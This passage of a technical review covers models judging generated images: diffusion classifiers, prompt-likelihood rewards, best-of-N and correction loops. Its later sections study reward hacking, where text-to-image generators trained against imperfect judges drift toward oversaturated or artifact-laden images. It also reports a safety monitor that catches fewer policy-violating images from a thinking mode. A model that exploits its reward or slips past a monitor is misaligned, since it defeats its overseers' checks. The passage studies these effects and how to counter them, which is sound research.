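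A generator with perfect probabilities would therefore also be an excellent judge of captions. But diffusion models can only estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of P(x | c), and this bound may be higher for the wrong caption even when the right caption has the higher probability.

Pixel detail also dominates these probabilities. The exact texture of a carpet affects P(x | c) far more than whether the caption says "left" or "right". *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium predicts noise added to its own images. By its figures, giving the model the prompt reduced the error by only about 2%, and any judgment about the prompt has to come from that difference.

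### Diffusion classifiers

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned the argument into a method called a diffusion classifier:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. For each candidate caption, have the diffusion model predict the noise, and measure the squared error of the prediction.
3. Repeat this with other noise samples and other amounts of noise, using the same samples for every caption.
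4. Choose the caption with the smallest average error.

A smaller average error is a proxy for a higher log P(x | c). The captions share the same noise samples because the error varies widely from sample to sample, while the difference in error between two captions varies much less. Medium amounts of noise are the most informative. With very little noise, the caption hardly affects the model's prediction, and with a lot of noise, little of the original image remains to compare with the caption.

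The method is slow because the model has to run many times for each caption. Even when Li and colleagues dropped unlikely captions early, it took 18 seconds to identify the breed of one pet and about 1,000 seconds to assign one picture to one of 1,000 categories.

The first results were encouraging. Winoground tests models on pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2.0 matched both captions correctly in 38.5% of cases, compared with 33% for OpenCLIP, 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. In the same month, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) reported that Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen could match attributes to the right objects, which CLIP couldn't.

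### Tests on photographs and on the model's own images

Larger tests gave more mixed results. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on 33 tasks from ten existing benchmarks. The best diffusion classifier beat CLIP on positions, but diffusion classifiers were worse at recognizing objects and counting. A better generator also isn't necessarily a better judge. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the best generator of the three, averaged 39%, while the earlier versions averaged 43%.

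The researchers suspected that the newer model did badly because the benchmark pictures looked unlike its own glossy, centered images. So they had each version generate images for GenEval's prompts, and three people picked out the correct ones. Each version then had to choose the right caption for each of these images from a list. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

| Prompt type | Images drawn correctly | Right caption for its own images | Right caption for Stable Diffusion 2.0's images | Guessing a caption |
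|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 77% | 98% | 78% | 1% |
| Counting | 72% | 96% | 68% | 25% |
| Color of each of two objects | 63% | 98% | 60% | about 1% |
| Position | 28% | 94% | 45% | 25% |

The model was much better at choosing captions for its own images than at drawing them, even allowing for guessing. Familiarity with the images made a large difference. Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose the right caption for its own counting images 96% of the time, while the newer model did so for the same images 68% of the time. Some of the image sets are small, though, with only 19 position images from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

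The newer model apparently had useful information about unfamiliar images that the standard method obscured. When Jeong and colleagues used 5% of a benchmark's labeled examples to set the weight of each noise level, the model's accuracy at matching colors to objects in computer-rendered scenes rose from 63% to 98%. On a test of positions in photographs, it rose only from 30% to 42%.

These tests use the same model to generate and to judge, but the table covers only the images that people approved. For position prompts, people rejected 287 of the model's 400 images, and a useful judge would have to reject them too. The model may well be lenient, because it drew those images by sampling from its own probabilities for the prompt and so probably assigns many of them a fairly high P(x | c). Jeong and colleagues found that the classifiers chose the original prompt less often when the failed images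 were included, so they must detect some failures, but this doesn't measure what share of bad images they would accept.

Diffusion classifiers have their own biases. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. Shown two fruits in their natural colors, the diffusion classifier gave the named fruit the right color 21% of the time and the other fruit's color 64% of the time. OpenCLIP did worse, at 11% and 87%. The diffusion classifier also did better on shape, size and temperature, but it did worse on materials, getting 8% right compared with OpenCLIP's 26%.

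However, Fathi and colleagues found that the method relied much more than OpenCLIP on the background and the largest object in a scene. This makes sense because it averages the error over the whole picture, so large areas count most. A malformed hand in a full-length portrait would have little effect on the average.

### Choosing among images for one prompt

A diffusion classifier ranks captions for one image, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning have to rank images for one caption. P(x | c) alone is a poor guide for ranking images because P(x) differs from image to image. For example, a plain gray square is easy to denoise with any caption, so it can score well without matching the caption.

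In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) rewarded a generator for denoising its own images accurately. When they trained it on every denoising step, it easily collapsed into producing blank or textureless images. They avoided this by training only on the later steps, and reported better lettering and closer matches to the prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this reward separates good images from bad ones. They generated 16 images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared pairs in which one image was more correct than the other. The reward was higher for the more correct image in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on a test of lettering, which is no better than guessing. It mostly measured how simple an image was, and its correlation with visual complexity on GenEval was −0.75.

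Bayes' rule suggests dividing by P(x), since P(c | x)/P(c) = P(x | c)/P(x). Lee and colleagues therefore measured the error twice, with and without the prompt:

D = log(error without the prompt) − log(error with the prompt)

D is large when the prompt helps the model predict the noise. If an image is easy to denoise only because it is simple, both errors are small and D stays near zero. D ranked 60% of pairs correctly on GenEval and 63% on lettering, which is better than chance but still weak.

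Even this weak judge was useful for training. With D as the only reward, the generator's lettering score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 and its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71. When the researchers used the same procedure with the uncorrected reward, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.47, and the images became simpler. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Kim and Cho's own released model scored much higher than that, but about the same as the original generator.

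### Reading the prompt back from the image

A VLM can estimate P(c | x) more directly, because it already predicts text from images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use this for a reward called SpectraReward. They show the VLM a generated image and measure how likely it finds each token of the original prompt, given the image and the tokens before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the reward is their average logarithm:

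R = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

The VLM doesn't write anything, so the same image always gets the same score. For example, suppose the prompt is "Two cats on a sofa", each word is one token, and a VLM gives these invented probabilities:

| Image | Two | cats | on | a | sofa | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats on a sofa | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.38 |
| Five cats on a sofa | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −1.02 |

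The second image scores lower only because "Two" has become unlikely. Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern with real images. Showing five cats instead of two mainly lowered the probability of "Two", and replacing a guitar with a chair sharply lowered the probability of "guitar".

Some words in a prompt are easy to predict without the image, such as "a" after "on". This doesn't matter in reinforcement learning that compares images made from the same prompt, because the prompt's text-only probability, P(c), is the same for all of them and cancels. The generator's probabilities, by contrast, needed a correction for P(x).

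The drop in R is harder to detect when the prompt is long. In a 200-token prompt, the same change in the score of "Two" would lower R by only 0.016, and small changes in the other tokens' scores could hide it. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling individual token scores to address this, but found no consistent benefit.

### Probabilities compared with verdicts

The same VLM can provide much better rewards when researchers use its probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward very similar to SpectraReward, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and Z-Image as the generator. Gemini 3 Flash compared images from before and after training, and the trained generator won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-32B for scores and used those as rewards instead, the trained generator won 28% and lost 31.3%.

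Liu and colleagues explain that the VLM often gave every image for a prompt the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from. A probability can still differ slightly between two images that would both get 4 out of 5. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast when training BAGEL. Training with scores from 1 to 5 lowered its GenEval result from 84.0 to 77.7, while using the probability of a "yes" when asked whether the image showed the prompt gave 83.1. Using the probability of the prompt itself raised the result to 89.5. So a judge that gives poor verdicts may still contain enough information to improve a generator.

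The gains weren't limited to BAGEL. SpectraReward raised Z-Image from 81.9 to 91.0 on GenEval and from 30.6 to 49.7 on the harder GenEval2.

### A unified model scoring its own images

In a unified model, the understanding branch can compute R for images from the generation branch. Huang and colleagues call this Self-SpectraReward. The reward in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, described earlier, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or e^R, so it ranks images for a prompt in the same order as R. In the cat example, it would give 0.69 and 0.36.

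Huang and colleagues also compared BAGEL's own judgments with those of outside VLMs. The table shows BAGEL's scores after training with each judge. TIIF tests instruction following, using short and long versions of its prompts.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
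| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BAGEL, without the generator's image features | 87.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

BAGEL did about as well with its own judgments as with those of much larger models. GenEval uses object detectors to score images, so mistakes shared between VLMs can't easily explain the gain on that benchmark. OmniGen2, another unified model, averaged 84.9 on four measures with judgments from its own 3-billion-parameter understanding branch, compared with 83.7 with those from Qwen3-VL-30B.

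The researchers attribute this to the match between judge and generator, which share an image encoder and training data. But part of the advantage may come from the detailed image features that BAGEL's generator uses, which its judge normally also receives. Without them, BAGEL's GenEval score is the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge (last row of the table). Differences of a point or two could also be chance.

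A larger judge can still help. Liu and colleagues found that using Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge led to a better generator than using Qwen3-VL-8B on most measures. This agrees with the improvement from 8B to 30B in the table, where the 235B model is the only exception to the trend.

### Defects that the prompt doesn't mention

All these scores measure how well an image fits its prompt, but an image can fit its prompt and still be defective. If the prompt is "a woman waving from a balcony", a six-fingered hand doesn't make any word of it harder to read back from the picture, so R would be about the same as for a picture with a normal hand.

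Adding "with five fingers" to the prompt might not help, because VLMs are biased toward the usual number. If a VLM gives "five" a probability of 0.9 for both hands, the word adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, just as "a" does.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A prompt for hot coffee implies steam, but its words may be almost as likely given a picture without steam. They also note that the reward doesn't directly measure beauty or safety. Liu and colleagues warn that their reward may miss subtle errors in lettering. But such a reward can help when the text it scores spells out the detail. They gave the VLM the exact wording requested for advertising posters and measured how likely it was to read that wording in the image. After training, the share of posters with all the text correct rose from 68% to 75%.

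The generator's own probability for an image, P(x | c), should reflect a malformed hand, because it depends on the whole picture and not only on what the prompt mentions. If nearly all the hands in the training images have five fingers, a sixth should make an image less likely. But the image's simplicity affects P(x | c) much more, and correcting for simplicity would probably remove the evidence about the hand as well. A malformed hand is presumably about as hard to denoise with the prompt as without it, so it would hardly change D.

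## Using a judge to choose or correct images

A judge can improve a system's output without changing the generator's parameters, either by choosing among several images (best-of-N) or by guiding corrections to one. In a correction loop, the generator draws one image, the judge identifies what is wrong with it, and the generator or a separate editor revises it. The judge then checks the revision, and the loop continues until the judge accepts an image or the system reaches a limit.

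Choosing only requires the judge to tell which image is better. To correct an image, it also has to identify the error and propose a fix, and it needs to leave good images alone.

### What choosing can add

Best-of-N often works as a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares images two at a time and the winners advance. Suppose each image is good with probability p, and the judge picks the good image over a bad one with probability q. The winner of a match is good if both images were good, or if only one was and the judge picked it:

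p² + 2p(1 − p)q

A tournament of eight images has three rounds, so the formula applies three times. If 70% of a generator's images are good, the winner is good 81% of the time when q is 0.6, 90% when q is 0.7 and over 99% when q is 0.95. A mediocre judge can therefore be quite useful. But the formula treats the eight images as independent, and no judge can help with a prompt that the generator gets wrong every time.

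### Multimodal RewardBench 2

MJ-Bench, from 2024, was an early test of how well models choose among generated images. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the test covered match with the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses newer generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It has 1,000 pairs of images generated from text prompts, 1,000 pairs of edited images, and two tasks that mix text and images. To find difficult pairs, the researchers had nine VLMs compare each pair in both orders, and discarded those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference, which left about half.

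The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human majority, in percent. Guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | Drawn images, all pairs | Both by the same generator | By different generators | Edited images, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 70.4 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
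| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 67.3 |

People agreed with one another about 95% of the time on generated images and 96% on edited ones. In best-of-N, one generator produces all the candidates, so the most relevant column is the one for pairs from the same generator. Every judge in the table scored 5 to 12 points lower on those pairs.

The selection of pairs exaggerates the gap between judges and people. Dropping pairs that were easy for the VLMs lowers the judges' scores, and dropping pairs that divided people raises the human score. The filter also removed any pair on which nearly all nine VLMs made the same mistake, so the benchmark is a poor measure of errors that judges share. It may have slightly favored Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't among the nine, over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were.

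Hu and colleagues also tested whether better judges lead to better images. For each task, two generators produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven judges each chose one through a knockout tournament. The judges' accuracy on the benchmark correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the images they chose, as measured by other benchmarks' metrics. Seven judges are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it was high for every generator and task.

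The gains were modest. With GPT-5 as the judge, the generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench. If 73% were the share of good images, the formula above would give about 89%. The actual gain was smaller, probably because FLUX draws some prompts well nearly every time and others almost never, so the eight candidates for a prompt are often all good or all bad.

Asking the judge the same question several times hardly improves its accuracy. A majority vote of nine verdicts raised accuracy by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models tested, and not at all for Qwen3-VL. These judges evidently make most of the same mistakes each time, unlike the models in *Humanity's First Exam*, whose errors were intermittent.

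### When strong generators draw both images

The subtler errors of newer generators may also make it harder to choose between images. Some older judges do badly on recent images. ImageReward, a judge trained on human preferences, agreed with people on only 54% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that such judges learned from the output of much weaker generators.

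*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge on several sets of edited images. It chose the image that people preferred in 84% of pairs from two other benchmarks, but in only 64% of pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 68%. The 20-point drop can't be attributed to stronger generators alone, because Multimodal RewardBench 2 also excludes easy pairs. That benchmark's own results suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on how close the two images are in quality. Two images from one generator are usually closer in quality than two from different generators, whether the generators are strong or weak.

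Some apparent mistakes by judges are really errors in the benchmarks. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that GenAI-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *GenArena*, contains mismatched images and wrong preference labels. Three experts relabeled the pairs, and the paper kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label.

### Scores, comparisons and ties

A judge can also choose by scoring each image separately and keeping the one with the highest score. This takes fewer steps than a tournament, but Li and colleagues found it much less accurate. Switching from scores to pairwise comparison raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 58% to 84% on EditScore-Bench, a set of edited images, and from 49% to 61% on generated images in GenAI-Bench. Comparisons were also more consistent than scores when repeated.

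A result of 49% is below chance, so the researchers probably counted equal scores as errors. If so, much of the improvement comes from forcing the judge to choose. In a separate test, they let the judge declare a tie between two images. On pairs where people had a clear favorite, it declared a tie 39% of the time and was right 55% of the time. When it had to choose, it was right 84% of the time.

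Li and colleagues attribute the ties to laziness, but the ties also carried information. When the judge could call a tie and still picked a winner, it was right about 89% of the time. If it gave the same verdicts on those pairs when forced to choose, it was right on about 75% of the pairs it would otherwise have called equal. For best-of-N, forcing a choice is better, because a 75% chance of picking the better image is better than picking at random. But a forced choice isn't evidence that the losing image needs correction, since judges in FOCUS also picked winners between equally good images.

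Newer models still produce many ties when they score images separately. *VIEScore2* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra this way on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Among the 1,000 pairs of drawn images, it gave equal scores to 285 and an unreadable answer for 59. Its accuracy was 61% with half credit for those pairs, and about 67% on the rest. These results don't show how well the model would do in direct comparisons.

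The treatment of ties makes published figures hard to compare. *Think Before You Score* reports that a 9-billion-parameter judge trained to reason before scoring beat GPT-4.1 on the drawn images in Multimodal RewardBench 2. But for judges that score images separately, its main results leave out ties, which usually makes a judge that often gives equal scores look better.

### How a wrong complaint can spoil a good image

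Rejecting a good image usually does little harm in best-of-N. In a correction loop, the same mistake makes the system edit an image that needed no changes, and the edit may damage it.

As in the section on measurement, let a be the share of good images that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad ones. Let f be the chance that an edit repairs a bad image, and h the chance that it spoils a good one. After one round of correction, the share of good images is:

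p − p(1 − a)h + (1 − p)(1 − b)f

The middle term is the share of images that were good until an edit spoiled them, and the last term is the share that an edit repaired.

With the judge from that section (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) and f and h both at 0.5, one round raises the share of good images from 70% to 77%. If the share starts at 95%, one round lowers it to 92%, because there are far more good images to spoil than bad ones to repair. The judge flags most of the spoiled images, so further rounds bring the share back up to 94%, and it levels off at about 95%, where it started.

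If the system instead redrew every rejected image from scratch until the judge accepted one, about 98% of the results would be good. Editing is better when a repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. This is most plausible for long, difficult prompts, where an image may be right except for one detail.

The best judge for filtering can therefore be a bad one for correction. In SalArt-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly every defect but raised far more false alarms than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Suppose each model kept these rates on generated images, and f equaled h. A round of correction guided by Gemini 3.1 Pro would then do net harm if more than about 67% of the images were already good. With Flash Lite, the threshold would be about 93%.

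### OmniVerifier

Zhang and colleagues, whose true-or-false test of nine VLMs appeared in the first section, also trained a judge for correction loops. They worried about what they call nitpicking. Generators rarely satisfy every detail of a complex prompt, and words such as "atmospheric" have no single correct depiction, so a judge can nearly always find something to criticize. If the training data labeled such images as wrong, the judge would learn to mark nearly every image as wrong.

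The researchers avoided this by starting from the image. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each image that mentioned only things clearly visible in it, which gave a reliable example of a match. They then made mismatches in two ways:

- GPT-5 changed the prompt, for example by adding an object or altering a color.
- The image model FLUX.1-dev painted over one object in the picture, and the prompt stayed the same.

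Another VLM, Seed 1.5-VL, answered each example ten times, and the researchers kept only those it got right at least six times. This removes many wrongly labeled examples, but also correctly labeled ones that a strong model often gets wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 28,000 examples to produce OmniVerifier-7B, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts.

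Training raised the judge's accuracy on ViVerBench, the researchers' true-or-false test, by 8 points, from 57% to 65%. In a correction loop, the judge must also identify what is wrong. When the benchmark also required a correct explanation for each mismatch, the gain shrank to less than 4 points, from about 52% to 56%. The benefit was much larger for the kinds of error closest to the training data. With explanations required, accuracy rose from 53% to 69% on whether the right objects were present and from 50% to 72% on their positions, but only from 44% to 46% on counting.

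A model can explain a preference badly even when it is told what the preference is. To produce training data for a judge, *RationalRewards* (2026) used a VLM to write explanations for people's recorded preferences. About 28% of the explanations failed a check of whether the recorded preference could be predicted from them.

In the correction loop, OmniVerifier writes an instruction to fix the problems it finds, and the generator edits the image accordingly. This repeats for at most ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared this loop with best-of-10 and with a loop that used Qwen2.5-VL-7B without verifier training. All scores in the table are out of 100.

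| Generator and benchmark | No judge | Best-of-10, OmniVerifier | Correction, untrained judge | Correction, OmniVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, T2I-ReasonBench | 55.5 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-Image, GenEval++ | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-Image-1, T2I-ReasonBench | 76.8 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-Image-1, GenEval++ | 68.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

Correction with OmniVerifier did best in all four rows and took about 47% as long as best-of-10, but the differences are small. Scores in each of GenEval++'s seven categories move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 prompts per category. On that assumption, correction gave Qwen-Image 12 more correct images out of 280, and best-of-10 gave it 5 more. The comparison also gives correction an advantage, because the researchers trained OmniVerifier to accept or reject single images and describe their errors, not to compare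 images.

The untrained judge's corrections reduced Qwen-Image's counting score from 90 to 85, and GPT-Image-1's score on prompts that combine colors and counts from 75 to 70. Each drop may amount to only two images, so it could be chance. But the formula for false alarms also predicts a drop, since Qwen-Image already got 90% of the counting prompts right and a weak judge had few errors to find. OmniVerifier's corrections didn't lower the score in any category.

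### Scientific drawings

A scientific drawing can look flawless and still be wrong, for example if it shows a series circuit where the problem asked for a parallel one. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,350 examples from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography to test judges on such errors. They made the incorrect examples by altering the code behind a diagram, having a model edit the picture, or changing the problem so that the picture was no longer a correct answer. Two experts in the subject had to approve each example.

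The judge has to give a verdict and an explanation for every image, and an editing instruction for each one it rejects. The last column of the table covers only the incorrect images, and a case is a success only if the verdict, explanation and instruction are all correct. Other models graded the explanations and instructions, and agreed with human experts about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Right verdict | Right verdict and explanation | Incorrect images with a workable fix |
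|---|---|---|---|
| SciGen-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 81.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.0% | 84.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 77.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.4% | 78.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 72.8% | 53.6% |
| OmniVerifier-7B | 58.7% | 46.0% | 9.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is much harder than identifying them. The figures in the table support this less clearly than they seem to, because the last column covers only incorrect images, while the verdict scores cover correct ones too. A judge that accepts nearly all the correct images but misses many incorrect ones would score well on verdicts and badly on fixes, even if every fix it proposed was perfect. Still, even the best judge gave a workable fix for fewer than two-thirds of the incorrect images.

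SciGen-Verifier-8B is the researchers' own judge, based on Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained it first on about 48,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for checking a list of relevant points before giving a verdict. Its training and test examples come from different problems but the same sources, so its lead over larger models may not carry over to other drawings. OmniVerifier's training on objects, attributes and positions, for example, was little help with circuits and graphs.

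The researchers then ran a correction loop of up to ten steps with Wan 2.6's image models. The system redrew the image if the judge listed three or more corrections or called for broad changes. Otherwise, it edited the existing image. The table shows scores on GenExam, a benchmark of exam-style drawing problems.

| Judge | First image | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4 | 58.9 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
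| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.0 | 58.3 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| SciGen-Verifier-8B | 58.7 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 59.2 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |

With all four judges, the first correction made the images slightly worse on average, and later ones made them better. Early edits may have spoiled some good images that later rounds repaired. Some of the drop may also come from a change of model, since one Wan model drew the first images and another made the edits. The scores of the first images differed by 0.7 points before any judge had influenced them, so only Seed-2.0-Pro's drop of 3.6 points is clearly larger than chance variation.

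The final gains of 3 to 6 points are more convincing, but they may not all come from the judge's advice. The loop also gives the generator up to nine more attempts, and the researchers didn't compare it with redrawing rejected images without advice. Stopping after one correction, as a developer might to save time, would have lowered the average score with every judge.

### Self-checking in commercial products

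OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, with a thinking mode that can search the web and reason while making an image. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model can double-check its output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the mode as producing a "thought-through final image", but gives no figures for how often the model finds or fixes mistakes in its images.

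The system card does report on another judge, a safety monitor that inspects finished images and blocks those that violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had a separate model grade the results, using the consensus of ten verdicts. In the standard mode, 22% of the images violated the policies, and the monitor caught 87% of those. In thinking mode, 6.7% violated them, and the monitor caught 77% of those.

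Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images, but those it did produce were harder for the monitor to catch. They may have been subtler, like the remaining errors of a stronger generator. When a separate check on the prompt is included, about the same share of all images, just under 1%, was forbidden but undetected in each mode. The published results don't include the monitor's false alarms on harmless images. These figures also aren't evidence about drawing errors such as sixth fingers or wrong shadows, because a forbidden image is different from a badly drawn one.

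In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that the new model is better at changing only what the user asks for, and that image quality holds up over repeated edits. If so, the model should be safer to use in a correction loop, because an unnecessary edit would be less likely to spoil a good image (a lower h). The announcement mentions checks for harmful images but not for drawing errors. OpenAI has since published a system card for version 2.6, listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

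Google's Nano Banana Pro also "thinks" before it generates, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Reasoning before drawing can prevent mistakes, as it did for BAGEL, but the model has to look at the finished image to find mistakes that the generator made while drawing.

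## Training a generator against a judge that misses defects

In best-of-N, a judge can only choose among images that the generator already draws. With eight attempts, it can make any kind of image at most eight times as common as before. Training has no such limit, because each round makes high-scoring images more likely and the next round starts from the changed generator. After thousands of rounds, a rare kind of image can become the usual one. If that kind of image often has a defect that the judge misses, the defect becomes common too.

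### How training can make hands worse

Suppose the prompt is "a woman waving from a balcony", and the judge scores only how well the image matches those words. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formula for the result of training when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of an image ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

Here R is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If an image with a malformed hand scores the same as one with a normal hand, their relative probabilities don't change, so training does nothing to fix hands.

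Now suppose 2% of the images are close-ups with the fingers spread toward the viewer. They show waving most clearly, so they score 0.9, and all other images score 0.6. But hands are harder to draw when every finger is visible, so 70% of the close-ups have a malformed hand, compared with 20% of the other images.

| | Close-ups | Malformed hands |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 2% | 21% |
| Best-of-8 | 15% | 27% |
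| Training, β = 0.1 | 29% | 35% |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 89% | 65% |
| Training, no penalty | 100% | 70% |

The judge in this example rewards close-ups, which come with malformed hands, but it never rewards the malformed hands themselves. He et al. call a reward hackable if a generator that maximizes it can be worse, by the true standard, than the generator that training started from. This reward is hackable, at least if the true standard gives more weight to the hands than to how clearly the woman waves.

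### Rewards for beauty and for matching the prompt

Something similar seems to happen in real training. In January 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reported the results of training Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards, separately and together. HPS is a judge trained on human preferences that mostly rewards attractive images. GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present. ORM is a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

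Each reward mainly improved the qualities it measured. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, and scores for beauty fell. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colors were still oversaturated.

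All four versions also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the judges could detect such artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one image with artifacts and one without, both for the same prompt.

| Judge | Clean image scores higher | Equal scores | Defective image scores higher |
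|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS picked the clean image only slightly more often than chance, and Aesthetic Score, which the researchers used only to monitor training, picked it less often than chance. GDino and ORM gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs, so they usually don't penalize artifacts. When their scores differed, they favored the clean image about three-quarters of the time, so they don't seem to reward artifacts directly. The artifacts may instead come with something else that these judges reward, as the malformed hands came with the close-ups.

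### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' own judge. It is the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a better prompt and unchanged parameters. The researchers started with about 200 labeled images and a simple prompt asking about unrealistic artifacts. A language model rewrote the prompt after looking at cases the VLM had misjudged, and the procedure kept the versions that worked best. The final prompt tells the VLM to look for problems such as blending errors and odd object placement, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the VLM answers "no" when asked whether the image has artifacts.

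The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the other rewards. The table shows realism scores from the WISE benchmark, converted to a 0–100 scale, for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a fourth judge.

| Reward | 1B model: alone / with ArtifactReward | 7B model: alone / with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.5 | 54.7 |
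| HPS | 45.2 / 57.6 | 47.5 / 66.1 |
| GDino | 41.0 / 55.5 | 51.7 / 63.0 |
| ORM | 47.5 / 56.0 | 58.0 / 63.6 |
| HPS + GDino | 48.1 / 57.7 | 57.0 / 64.7 |
| T2I-R1 | 49.5 / 55.8 | 59.3 / 64.5 |

Every reward made the small model's images more realistic, even though most of these judges barely detect artifacts. The larger model's images were more realistic to begin with, and HPS and GDino each made them less realistic when used alone. Using the two together raised realism by about two points, and adding ArtifactReward to the pair raised it by another eight. ArtifactReward also made the images less attractive, reducing the 7B model's aesthetic score from 65.3 to 58.2 when added to HPS.

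These gains are weaker evidence about artifacts than they appear, because GPT-4o, which assigned the scores, missed most defects in the tests of anatomical errors. It may have been responding partly to more natural colors. ArtifactReward also mostly improved results on two other model-based benchmarks, though on one of them, adding it to HPS and GDino slightly lowered the larger model's visual quality score. The researchers report no human ratings of the trained generators.

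A specialist judge doesn't need to be very accurate to counteract a bias like the one toward close-ups. If a second judge subtracted an average of 0.1 for a malformed hand in the earlier example, training with β = 0.05 would end with malformed hands in 20% of images instead of 65%. Most of the images would still be close-ups, but about three-quarters of those would have normal hands.

### Higher scores, lower human ratings

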